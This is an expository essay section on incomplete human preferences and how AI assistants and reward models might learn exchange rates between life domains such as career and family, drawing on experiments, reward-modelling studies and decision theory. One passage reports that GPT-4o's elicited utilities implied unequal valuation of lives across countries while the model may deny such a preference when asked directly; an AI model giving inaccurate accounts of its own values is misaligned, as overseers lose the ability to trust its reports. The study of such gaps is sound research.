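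Halevy and colleagues calculated how much people with complete preferences could hedge, and counted only choices beyond that limit as signs of incomplete preferences. In each of twelve rounds, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could leave the choice of bet to chance. For each bet, they also stated what chance of winning would make an ordinary lottery equally good, either as one number or as a range. A person with precise beliefs gives two numbers that add up to 100%, and has reason to leave the choice to chance only if both are 50%.

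People randomised in 63% of the rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases and hedging another 38%. The remaining 30% did not fit even the very general models of complete preferences that the researchers considered. Within their framework, this 30% is a minimum for incompleteness, because someone without a complete ranking may happen to make choices that fit one.

Two of the rounds are especially relevant to comparisons across life domains. One showed two squares and the other two rectangles, with almost the same areas. The squares differed only in side length, while the rectangles differed in both height and width. People found the larger shape about equally often (58% for the squares, 55% for the rectangles), but they gave both bets an even chance 50% of the time for the squares and only 18% for the rectangles. The share of choices that did not fit complete preferences rose from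 19% for the squares to 28% for the rectangles. Having to weigh two dimensions against each other seems to make people less able to rank options, even when it hardly affects how often they are right.

But one of the two shapes was always larger, and everyone wanted to win the bet, so the missing rankings came from people's beliefs about which shape was larger. A ruler would have settled the question. Being unable to rank two options therefore doesn't prove that there is no ranking to find. Someone who thinks any two options can be compared could say the same about careers in law and music, though no one has a way to measure careers as a ruler measures shapes.

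The proportions from these experiments, such as 87%, 39% and 30%, measure different things. The 87% is people who were unsure about some amount of money for a given lottery, the 39% is people who ever said "I don't know", and the 30% is cases of randomising. Together they show that many people will decline to rank some options when they can. No participant had to weigh a career against a family. If people leave some money gambles unranked, it is reasonable to expect them to leave more pairs unranked between life domains, but how many more is a guess.

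### What an AI system can learn from choices

Wang argues that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish unranked options from equally good ones or from options about which the person is uncertain. In his example, a person chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona. The person may prefer Lisbon, may have no preference and have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. An AI system that learns from the choice receives the same data in all three cases.

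A chatbot may give two answers a 50% chance each because people found them equally good, because it has too little data, or because people could not rank them, so the probabilities alone do not show which explanation is right. Systems that keep several objectives separate can list the options that no other option beats on every objective, but this list does not show which of those options people would rank. For example, if eating cake is one of the objectives, the list can include both preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake, although nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

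Wang thinks the problem would remain even if experts in ethics agreed on everything. They might agree that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact weighting of the two is correct. An AI that used one exact weighting would then be more precise than the people whose values it is supposed to follow. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes a similar point about economics, whose standard models represent people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy.

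A developer could add an option such as "I can't rank these" to the annotation screen. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because respondents would have to know the difference between having no ranking, being indifferent and being uncertain. The experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti suggests that Wang is partly right. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93% said that the two were exactly the same and fewer than 1% said "I don't know", so people can evidently tell indifference from the lack of a ranking without any training in philosophy. But when two gambles differed only in payments that the researchers had hidden, 36% said "I don't know". People may give this answer because they lack facts or because they lack a preference, and a developer who collected it would still have to find out which.

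One way to find out why a person cannot rank the options is to supply the facts and ask again. If the person can then rank them, the difficulty was ignorance. If not, the person may have no ranking, or may need more time or experience. Whichever philosopher is right, developers could at least use these follow-up questions to identify answers they should not treat as firm preferences.

### Whether every action implies a trade-off

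A developer may object that the dispute makes no practical difference. An assistant that fills a free evening with interview preparation instead of a family visit has put the interview first. A self-driving car has to pick a path at every moment, and engineers usually have it minimise a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, so they have to choose the weights. On this view, every action gives up one thing for another, so every system that acts has an exchange rate, and developers may as well estimate the best one.

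The assistant cannot avoid acting, and an evening spent on one thing is lost to the other, but these choices reveal an exchange rate only if preferences are assumed to be complete. Under that assumption, as Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, economists can read a person's preferences directly from the person's choices. The experiments were designed to test the assumption, so it cannot be used to dismiss their results.

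One month, the person who values weekly contact at between 10,000 and 20,000 accepts a job that pays 15,000 more and ends the contact. In another month, in the same situation, the person turns down a job that would also end the contact but pays 16,000 more. If each choice expressed a ranking, contact would be worth at most 15,000 and also at least 16,000, which is impossible. But the person did not choose the worse option either time. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. The second does not require a complete ranking.

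Nielsen and Rigotti describe economic models that make the same distinction. In these models, choices are complete because people always end up doing something, though the choices may be circular. People's tastes may be incomplete, but the rankings they do contain are consistent. Nielsen and Rigotti used two versions of each question to measure both choices and tastes. The version with "I don't know" had a lower rate of circular patterns, as we would expect from such models.

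The objection is stronger when an assistant makes many choices. If it treats the same trade-off differently from one day to the next, it may leave the person worse off than a consistent rule would, and a consistent rule can look like a fixed exchange rate. That is a good reason for the assistant to be consistent, but it is not evidence that the person had this rate all along. A person can also acquire a preference by choosing. Someone who becomes a clarinettist may come to care more about music, and Chang thinks that people can give themselves reasons by committing to one of two options on a par. Asked to compare law and music ten years later, the clarinettist will probably give a firm answer, but researchers could not infer from it whether the two careers were ranked on the day of the choice.

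A developer who mistakes a choice for a ranking can also take decisions away from the person. After seeing the person accept the job that paid 15,000 more, an assistant might conclude that weekly contact is worth no more than that, then rearrange family visits for any work that pays above that rate. The person might have turned down some of that work, just as they turned down the 16,000.

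## Adding judgments and anchors that link domains

A single job decision is weak evidence of how much a person values weekly family contact. Developers can collect better evidence by asking people more questions that compare outcomes across domains, having people judge outcomes from every domain by a shared standard, or having a language model answer for them. Any of these will connect the comparison graph, but the meaning of the resulting exchange rate depends on who answered and what they were comparing. If a person has a range of exchange rates rather than a single one, even the best answers can show only roughly where that range lies.

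### Choosing the linking questions

Take the seven career and family outcomes again. Single-domain answers put the promotion at 4 and the layoff at 0, and they put weekly contact 2 units above holiday-only contact. Suppose the correct constant for the family rewards is 4, so weekly contact stands at 6 and holiday-only contact at 4. A developer who knows the distances within each domain can measure the gap with any cross-domain pair, but some pairs need far more answers than others:

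| Linking question | Share choosing the family outcome | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday-only contact or the promotion | 50% | 100 |
| Weekly contact or the promotion | 88% | about 240 |
| Weekly contact or the layoff | 99.8% | about 10,100 |

Because nobody knows in advance which pair will split people evenly, a developer can ask a few questions, fit the model, and next ask about the pair whose predicted split is closest to even. If 20 people in a row choose weekly contact over the layoff, the next question should offer a better job or less contact.

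Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the same reasoning to reward models that score texts by their features. The information that a set of comparisons gives about the weights is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,(\phi_A - \phi_B)(\phi_A - \phi_B)^{\top}$$

where φ is the list of an answer's features and p is the predicted chance that people choose A. A useful pair therefore has an uncertain result and two answers with different features. Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality, a rule that picks the batch of pairs for which the determinant of this matrix is largest. The determinant is zero if the comparisons leave any combination of weights completely unknown.

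If a feature marks answers about family, single-domain pairs give no information about its weight, so the determinant stays at zero until the batch includes a cross-domain pair. This rule would therefore pick linking questions without explicit instructions about domains, but only if the candidate pool contains some. The pool may contain none if developers build it from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

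An uneven split can be better than an even one for learning the weight of a feature that comes in degrees. If two jobs differ only in salary, the formula gives the most information when the difference is large enough for about 92% of people to choose the higher salary. A smaller difference makes the choice harder to predict, but it also gives less information about the value of each extra unit. The marker can differ only by 1, so a linking question cannot be made more informative by using a larger difference.

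Developers also have to decide which domains to link. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, study judgments of how many times better one option is than another, and assume that all judgments are equally noisy. They prove that if the effective resistance between two options is R, comparing them directly reduces it more than any other single new comparison, to R/(1 + R). Suppose careers are connected to family only through health and then friendship, with one judgment per link. Each link has a resistance of 1, so the total is 3. A direct judgment between careers and family lowers the total to 0.75, whereas repeating one of the three existing comparisons lowers it only to 2.5. If the resistance had started at 0.5, a direct judgment would have lowered it only to 0.33, so new links help most where connections are poor.

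When people make choices instead of giving ratios, comparing two items directly can be a poor way to link them. Asking people to choose between weekly contact and the layoff gives almost no information, and linking the two through holiday-only contact and the promotion works much better. The choice of questions also matters less as comparisons are added to the graph. Han and colleagues note that in a well-connected graph, the effective resistance between two items depends mostly on how many comparisons include each of them.

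Calvo Pascual and Mazurek add a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program estimates the chance that the leading option is worse than the best one by more than a set tolerance, and stops once that chance is low enough. In simulations with a tolerance of 5% and an accepted risk of 10%, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions. The loss at stopping exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of runs. An assistant planning one evening could use such a rule, since it only has to choose between a few suggestions. But the simulated judges all had an exact scale, so the results may not carry over to a person who cannot rank some of the options.

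### Comparing answers to different prompts

The simplest way to link domains for a chatbot is to show an annotator two prompts, each with an answer, and ask which answer is better. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports an early test of this and argues that comparisons across prompts are easier to get right because the answers differ more in quality. Two answers by the same chatbot to the same prompt are often about equally good, but some prompts get better answers than others. If the reward difference between two answers to the same prompt typically has a standard deviation of 1, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks the better answer 67.5% of the time. If mixing prompts doubles the variance of that difference, the judge's accuracy rises to 72.5%.

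The researchers used two public sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and answers from six language models. For each setting, they collected 40,000 comparisons, either between two answers to one prompt or between answers to randomly chosen prompts. They trained reward models on these comparisons, then used the reward models to pick the best of 500 answers to each new prompt. The reward models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better answers for both sets of prompts and all six language models.

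Comparing answers across prompts helped most when answers to the same prompt had similar scores. The researchers scored ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. In the first, which paired the two middle-ranked answers, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons improved the results substantially. In the second, which paired the best answer with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons made little difference. Randomly drawn pairs of answers to one prompt had reward differences about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary annotation probably has the same problem.

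Shen and colleagues followed this up in 2025 by letting the program choose which pairs to label. In each round it selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. They tried eight selection rules with three language models. Comparisons across prompts made all eight rules more efficient, and most helped the rule that picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. D-optimality performed best whether comparisons were within or across prompts.

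Both studies used an existing reward model as the annotator instead of people, with some random errors added in the 2024 experiments. The reward model gives every answer a number, so a common scale was guaranteed, and the errors depended only on the difference between two numbers. People may find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, just as they find trade-offs between many features harder. Both studies also tested the trained models only on answers to the same prompt, where any constant for the prompt cancels. They show that comparisons across prompts can help a model rank answers within a prompt, but they did not test whether the model also learned the right differences between prompts.

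Shen and colleagues state that comparisons across prompts assume that a single reward function exists and that people's choices follow it. They think this is reasonable when two prompts differ by one word that doesn't change the meaning. For very different prompts, they accept that the reward function may be too irregular for what a model learns about one to help with the other.

The wording of the question also matters. An annotator who prefers an answer about salary negotiation to one about visiting parents has probably judged which advice is better, not whether career matters more than family. To learn how annotators weigh career against family, developers have to describe outcomes in people's lives and ask annotators which they would rather have.

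### A shared reference point

People can compare outcomes from every domain with one reference outcome, called an anchor, instead of with each other. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) describes a simple version for ranking pictures. A program picks one picture, gives it a score of 0.5, and scores every other picture by its predicted chance of beating that one. A hundred pictures need only 99 comparisons to form a connected graph. But any two other pictures are linked only through the anchor, so the errors of both comparisons add up. Pictures much better than the anchor also beat it almost every time, so very good pictures are hard to tell apart.

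"No change" is a natural anchor for decisions about a person's life. Suppose the person has the old job and sees the family monthly. People in this position can compare the promotion with no change, and weekly contact with no change, without weighing a job against a family. Both sets of answers then share a zero point, which removes the gap between the domains.

The exchange rate still depends on assuming that both sets of answers are equally noisy, as it did with the four combinations of job and contact. A single anchor fixes the zero point but not the unit.

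### Two thresholds on one scale

A second anchor can set the unit of the scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model in which each answer has an average reward r and a spread s, which is larger when people disagree about it. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, because multiplying every r and s by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

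The researchers therefore add two yes-or-no labels for each answer, which show whether its reward reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. We can think of these as "acceptable" and "good". If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the chance of reaching threshold k is

$$q_k = \Phi\left(\frac{r - \tau_k}{s}\right)$$

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, equals q₁ and q₂. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

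$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Here is how this would work for life outcomes, with "acceptable" set at 0 and "good" at 2:

| Outcome | Rated at least acceptable | Rated good | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 84% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Weekly contact | 98% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Monthly contact | 84% | 16% | 1 | 1 |

The promotion and weekly contact have the same average rating, but people disagree more about the promotion. The ratings place all three outcomes on one scale without any comparison between them. Unequal noise is no longer a problem because the method measures each outcome's spread separately.

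Fang and colleagues tested the method on four public datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. With a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on MultiPref, the ordinary Bradley-Terry version got 71.7% of choices right on the benchmark RewardBench. A version with averages and spreads but no anchors got 73.2%, and the versions with two anchors got between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the differences were smaller and anchors did not always help. Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%, while the version with anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%. In tests with a smaller language model, using half of the anchor labels kept most of the benefit.

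The anchor labels in these tests came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. The versions without anchors received no such labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information in a strong judge's opinions rather than from fixing the scale.

### Whether "good" means the same for a career and a family

The equations assume that the thresholds are the same for every prompt. Suppose people are stricter about careers, so that "acceptable" lies at 1 and "good" at 3 for jobs, while the family thresholds stay at 0 and 2. The percentages in the table would then mean that the promotion has an average reward of 3, one unit above weekly contact. If the two career thresholds were twice as far apart, all differences between jobs would be twice as large as they seem. The gap between the domains and the relative size of their units therefore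 still depend on two unknown thresholds, which more ratings of the same kind cannot determine.

People may not rate every domain by the same standard. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, one rating point of family well-being was worth about four points of sleep, so treating the points as equal would have misjudged what people would trade. People seem to rate sleep against what they expect of sleep, and a "good" night's sleep need not be as valuable as a "good" relationship with one's children. Asking how good an outcome would be for the person's life as a whole might help, but the person would then have to weigh the domains against each other, and no one else would see how they did it.

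Developers can check the standard with a few linking questions that ask people to choose between a career outcome and a family outcome with the same average rating. An even split would support the shared thresholds, and with 100 answers, developers could measure any difference to within about 0.4 units. The check is worth repeating for outcomes that people rate as merely acceptable, because the thresholds may agree at one level but not at another. Developers could then collect most of the data cheaply through ratings and use direct choices to keep the two scales aligned.

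### Letting a language model answer

A language model can answer thousands of linking questions in an afternoon, including questions that people would refuse to answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders. They used a program to pick the most informative pairs, which gave more accurate results than the same number of random pairs. They then fitted one scale to each model's answers, with an average and a spread for every outcome.

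The fit was better for larger models. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples contained circular preferences. The researchers take this as evidence that large models have coherent values across very different domains. But the models had to reply with "A" or "B" for every pair, and the experiments on people show that a forced choice can hide the fact that someone has no ranking.

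To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the amount of each good and fitted a logarithmic curve:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two amounts have the same worth when their curves give the same number. In a made-up example, N extra family visits a year are worth ln N + 1, and N thousand of extra salary is worth 0.5 ln N. One visit then equals about 7,400 of extra salary. If the salary curve had a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would equal about 12,200, so a modest error in a curve can become a large error in the exchange rate. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the method implied that one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The researchers say the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

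### How much the context changes the scale

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held when they translated or reworded the questions or put unrelated text before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, giving five models the same choices while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task. The 50 outcomes covered six domains, including money, human lives, animals and world events. Each model answered every pair 20 times in each setting, and the researchers fixed "no change" at zero throughout to make the scales comparable.

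The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and a human life changed by a factor of about 1.9. In the free evening example, interview preparation was worth 1.5 times as much as the family visit. A 2.47-fold shift could reduce that ratio to 0.6 and reverse the suggestion.

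Some pairs shifted by a factor of 20 or more, but these extremes probably overstate the problem. The rates are ratios of distances from "no change", so when an outcome is valued almost the same as no change, a tiny shift in its value can change the ratio enormously. The median is less affected by this. Trhlik and colleagues did not establish whether a model's values change with the task or the model is predicting what the user would want to write. Either way, a developer who uses a model to supply links between domains faces an unstable exchange rate. Asking in several settings would at least show how wide the range is. The setting without a task is not a neutral choice, since its results were among the most unusual.

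Even a stable scale may not predict what a model does outside comparison questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scales that predicted 94% of the choices by seven models that were not used in the fitting. They then told the models that good work on a writing task would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome each text was written for preferred the text for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. In a similar test, a plain instruction to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models could have done better work. The scales may still be useful for advice, since Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations.

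### Answering for a particular person

An assistant is more likely to have to judge what its user wants than what the model itself prefers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested such judgments by giving six models a written description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. They asked each model for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, with buying nothing as the zero point. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If the person would pay at most 500 for one flight and 420 for another, and both cost the same, the second should have to become 80 cheaper to be as good as the first.

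The models' answers often did not add up in this way. The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and in 2% to 13% they clearly favoured different offers. Even the best-fitting set of values differed from the answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. Breaking one change into 8 or 16 small steps and adding up the answers gave larger errors than using two steps. Linking careers to family through a long chain of small comparisons could have the same problem.

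All these items had prices, and each comparison stayed within one kind of purchase, so questions about careers and families could easily be harder. People are inconsistent too, and the study did not measure whether they would have done better. Ford and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent model could still assign values that the person would reject.

When a language model supplies the judgments that link domains, the resulting exchange rate between domains is the model's own or its estimate of the person's. GPT-5.4's success in predicting choices between life stories suggests that such an estimate can be useful for an average person. Mazeika and colleagues reduced a model's political bias by retraining it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. They based the simulated citizens on census data, so the training target was a prediction of what people would choose.

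Developers who combine answers from people and a model need to keep the two sets separate. Suppose 25 people split evenly between the promotion and weekly contact, while a model chooses the promotion in 73% of 10,000 answers. Pooling the answers puts the promotion one unit ahead, with a standard error of about 0.02. This estimate looks precise, but it reflects the model's answers almost entirely. The developer could instead ask both the people and the model other linking questions and measure how much their estimated gaps between options typically differ. If the typical difference is one unit, the model's 10,000 answers deserve less weight than the 25 human ones, and the combined estimate puts the promotion only 0.14 units ahead.

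## Acting when the scale is left open

A lead of 0.14 units is a weak reason for an assistant to put a promotion ahead of weekly family contact. Developers can keep every exchange rate that fits the answers, rather than picking one, and let the assistant decide alone only when all of those rates favour the same option. This works both when a person has an exact rate that the data do not reveal and when the person has only a range, though some objections are much stronger in the second case.

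### Ranking by agreement

If a person can rank every pair of options and the ranking has no sudden jumps, a single function can describe it. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) credits this result to Gérard Debreu. When the person can't rank some pairs, a set of functions U replaces the single one, and a ranking holds only if every function in U agrees, as with the range of salaries earlier. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of choice under uncertainty without complete preferences in 1962. The version with a set of functions came later, and perhaps its earliest explicit example in decision theory is Truman Bewley's 1986 work.

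Decisions about jobs also involve chance, since a new job may or may not end the weekly visits. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed when the same idea works for gambles. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives the formula:

$$p \succsim q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbf{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbf{E}_q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \in U$$

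Here p and q are gambles, and E_p[u] is the average score u gives to the outcomes of p. The person's rankings must be consistent and must not jump when the chances change slightly. They must also satisfy independence, which means mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.

The rankings determine the set U, apart from changes that don't affect them, such as adding a constant to any function in U or multiplying it by a positive number. These changes are harmless as long as the assistant acts only when all the functions agree.

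### Which offers the range settles

Suppose a person has their old job and weekly family contact. In the earlier examples, the promotion is 2 job units better than the old job, running the company is 5 units better, and a sideways move is 1 unit worse. Contact rises in two equal steps, from holidays only to monthly and from monthly to weekly. If answers about family are between one and four times as noisy as answers about jobs, each step of contact is worth between 1 and 4 job units.

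| Offer | Gain if a step of contact is worth 1 | Gain if it is worth 4 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, weekly contact | 2 | 2 | Accept |
| Running the company, monthly contact | 4 | 1 | Accept |
| Running the company, holidays only | 3 | −3 | Open |
| Promotion, monthly contact | 1 | −2 | Open |
| Sideways move, monthly contact | −2 | −5 | Decline |

The gain changes linearly with the exchange rate, so checking both ends of the range is enough. The assistant can give firm advice on three of the five offers without knowing the rate. The other two remain undecided because their break-even rates, 2 for the promotion and 2.5 for running the company, lie inside the range.

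A person's answer about one offer can also settle another. If they would refuse to run the company with holiday-only contact, a step of contact is worth more than 2.5 units to them, so they should also refuse the promotion with monthly contact. If they would accept, the range for a step's value narrows to between 1 and 2.5 units, and the promotion remains undecided.

Each error-free answer to a question whose break-even rate is in the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so five such answers would narrow it from 3 units to about 0.1. But real answers are noisy. Based on the standard errors given earlier, 25 evenly divided answers about the promotion leave a 95% range about 1.6 units wide, and 100 leave a range about 0.8 units wide.

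### Rules for the choices that stay open

Suppose the two open offers arrive at the same time. The person can stay in the old job with weekly family contact, take the promotion with monthly contact, or run the company and see the family only at holidays. Asking the person respects their preferences best, but an assistant cannot ask about everything.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes two rules for choosing with several utility functions. The more lenient rule excludes an option only if some other option beats it on every function. The stricter rule keeps only options that are best on at least one function. The promotion passes the lenient rule because staying is worse than the promotion at low rates and running the company is worse at high rates. It fails the stricter rule because at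 every rate at least one of the other two options is better.

Other rules pick a single option by averaging over the range or by guarding against the worst case:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Exclude an option only if another beats it at every rate | Any of the three |
| Keep only options that are best at some rate | Staying or the company |
| Take the highest average, with all rates equally likely | Staying and the company tie |
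| Take the best worst case, compared with staying | Staying |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Promotion |

Regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the one that would have been best at the true rate. Depending on the rate, either staying or running the company could be 3 units worse than the other. The promotion is never more than 2 units worse than the best option, so the regret rule selects it even though no rate makes it the best.

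Averaging over the range brings back a single scale. The average gain equals the gain at the average rate, so the assistant acts exactly as if a step of contact were worth 2.5 job units. At that rate, staying beats the promotion, which gains 2 job units but loses one step of contact. The 2.5 depends on the prior, the assumption about how likely each rate is, and on how we write the rate. It is the average if all rates from 1 to 4 job units per step are equally likely. We can also write the same range as 0.25 to 1 steps of contact per job unit. If all of those values are equally likely, the average is 0.625, so the promotion's 2 job units are worth 1.25 steps and the promotion beats staying.

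Still, an explicit prior is better than a software default, because developers can inspect it and update it. The assistant can also use it to judge when a question is worth asking. If all rates from 1 to 4 are equally likely, knowing the true rate would improve the decision about the promotion by 0.17 units on average, and the decision about running the company by 0.75. If an interruption makes the person 0.3 units worse off, the assistant should ask only about running the company.

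The worst-case rule depends on where we put zero. If we put it at staying, the other options can be 2 or 3 units worse, so the rule selects staying. If we instead set a layoff with holiday-only contact at zero for every rate, staying is worth at least 4, the promotion at least 5, and running the company always 7, so the rule selects the company. This change only adds a constant to each function, so the agreed rankings stay the same. The person's present situation is a natural zero point, but using it favours whatever they already do. If they already ran the company and saw their family only at holidays, the rule would favour continuing.

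### A bonus in a sealed envelope

Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010) raised a puzzle about incomplete preferences known as opaque sweetening. Suppose one envelope contains the promotion with monthly contact and another contains the old job with weekly contact. The person cannot rank the two, and a coin toss has decided which envelope is on the left. Someone then adds a small bonus, worth 0.1 job units, to the envelope on the right. Should the person take the envelope with the bonus?

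Every function in U ranks the envelope on the right higher, because both envelopes offer the same two arrangements with the same chances, and only that one has the bonus. But the person also knows that they would not prefer it if they could see inside, because the bonus is too small to settle the choice between the promotion and weekly contact, whichever of them it comes with. It seems odd to prefer an envelope now while knowing that seeing the contents would remove the preference. Hare concludes that they should take the bonus anyway.

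The puzzle disappears if the person has an exact exchange rate but doesn't know it. Whatever the rate is, the right-hand envelope is worth 0.1 more on average. If there is no exact rate, Hare's defenders can answer that the person is choosing between two sets of chances, and that the right-hand envelope offers a better version of each outcome with the same probability.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) gives an example that this answer does not cover. A consumer has no settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. Compared with keeping what they have now, they do not prefer to gain four apples and lose two oranges, or to gain four oranges and lose two apples. A coin toss between these trades gives them one more apple and one more orange on average. If the functions in U add up the value of the fruit, they all rank the coin toss above what the consumer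 has now, although the consumer would not prefer either of its results to what they have now.

Lederman finds this implausible and proposes Negative Dominance, the principle that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete in enough ways, so anyone who accepts it has to give up the representation by a set of functions. Lederman develops a consistent theory that gives up this representation and still recommends taking Hare's bonus.

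The best reply is that an assistant makes many decisions for the same person. After 100 of these coin tosses, the consumer would have about 100 more apples and 100 more oranges, give or take 30 of each, and would clearly prefer that to what they had. Someone who refuses each toss because neither result is preferable misses this gain. This reply is weaker for a choice that a person makes once, such as moving to another country for work.

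### Losses over a sequence of choices

If an assistant may pick any option that the range leaves open, two permitted choices can add up to a loss. Suppose a person has the promotion with monthly contact and a small bonus. The assistant swaps this for the old job with weekly contact, which is allowed because the person cannot rank the two. Later it swaps the old job for the promotion with monthly contact but no bonus, which is also allowed, and the person ends up where they started but without the bonus.

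Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind, called a money pump, to argue that rational preferences must be complete. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) side with Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent avoids the loss if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. The assistant gave up the promotion with the bonus, so it would refuse the promotion without the bonus. Sami Petersen has turned this reply into a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

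The rule requires the assistant to remember past offers, and two people with the same preferences and options could get different advice because one of them once turned down a better offer. The assistant also has to judge when two offers are comparable. A family visit that someone gave up in March may not be worth the same in June if a parent has since fallen ill.

The assistant could instead use one rate from inside the range for all routine choices. This also prevents the loss and needs no memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only that preferences can be completed coherently, and a fixed rate is one way to complete them.

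### Filling the gap by explicit rules

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, prefers to fill in the missing scale. Armstrong starts from partial preferences, such as wishing to be rich instead of poor, which compare situations in one respect and hold everything else fixed. The goal is to combine them into a single utility function, partly because Armstrong expects such functions to stay more stable than other kinds of preferences when an AI modifies itself.

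In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), Armstrong gives each partial preference a weight, which sets a target distance between the outcomes it compares. The method then finds the utilities that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors from these targets. This fixes the distances within each group of linked outcomes (a component of the comparison graph) but not between groups, so Armstrong shifts every group to the same average utility.

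A ridge penalty has the same effect even if no one intends it. When a reader of *Toy model piece #5* asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that no information currently distinguishes the groups.

Readers had already found problems with equal averages in an earlier version, *Toy model piece #1*. One reader considered a preference for more social connection when everyone has food, water and shelter, and a preference for living in a country with a good social safety net when in extreme poverty. Equal averages would make the prosperous worlds no better on average than the poor ones. Armstrong replied that one could add a third preference, for having all needs met over extreme poverty. The rule therefore gives a sensible result here only after someone supplies a comparison between the two groups.

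Another problem is that adding near-copies of one outcome can shift the utilities of its whole group. Suppose one group has four outcomes with utilities −3, −1, 1 and 3, and another has three, with −2, 0 and 2. If we add two slightly worse copies of the lowest outcome in the group of three, the earlier version raises the utility of that group's best outcome from 2 to 4, above the other group's best. Armstrong answered that people's preferences between such copies should have very little weight.

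Under the later rule, low weights do not solve the problem. Four extra copies with almost the same utility as the original still pull down the group's average, and restoring the average to zero raises the best outcome to 3.1. *Categorial preferences and utility functions* makes the same point about outcomes that a person is almost indifferent between. A developer who listed several slightly different layoffs would make the promotion look better compared with weekly family contact.

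The relative strength of different preferences also depends on a convention. *Toy model piece #2* considers a preference for one world and a preference against another. One way of putting them on a common scale gives the preference against a world far more influence on the total. Armstrong finds this acceptable because avoiding one world leaves all the others open. Applied to careers and families, such a convention would help set the exchange rate without anyone having compared the two.

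Armstrong would get more comparisons by asking people short hypothetical questions. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that this step hides much of the difficulty, because the AI has to work out what a person had in mind as well as which option they preferred. Armstrong gives rules for using partial preferences and their weights, but no reliable way to measure either.

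### Keeping several values apart

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should not rank options for a person who has not ranked them. If it did this with careers, for example, it might steer the person towards the ones it scores highest. They accept a single reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost. For broader decisions, they recommend methods that can leave options unranked, such as rewards with several components or utilities given as intervals.

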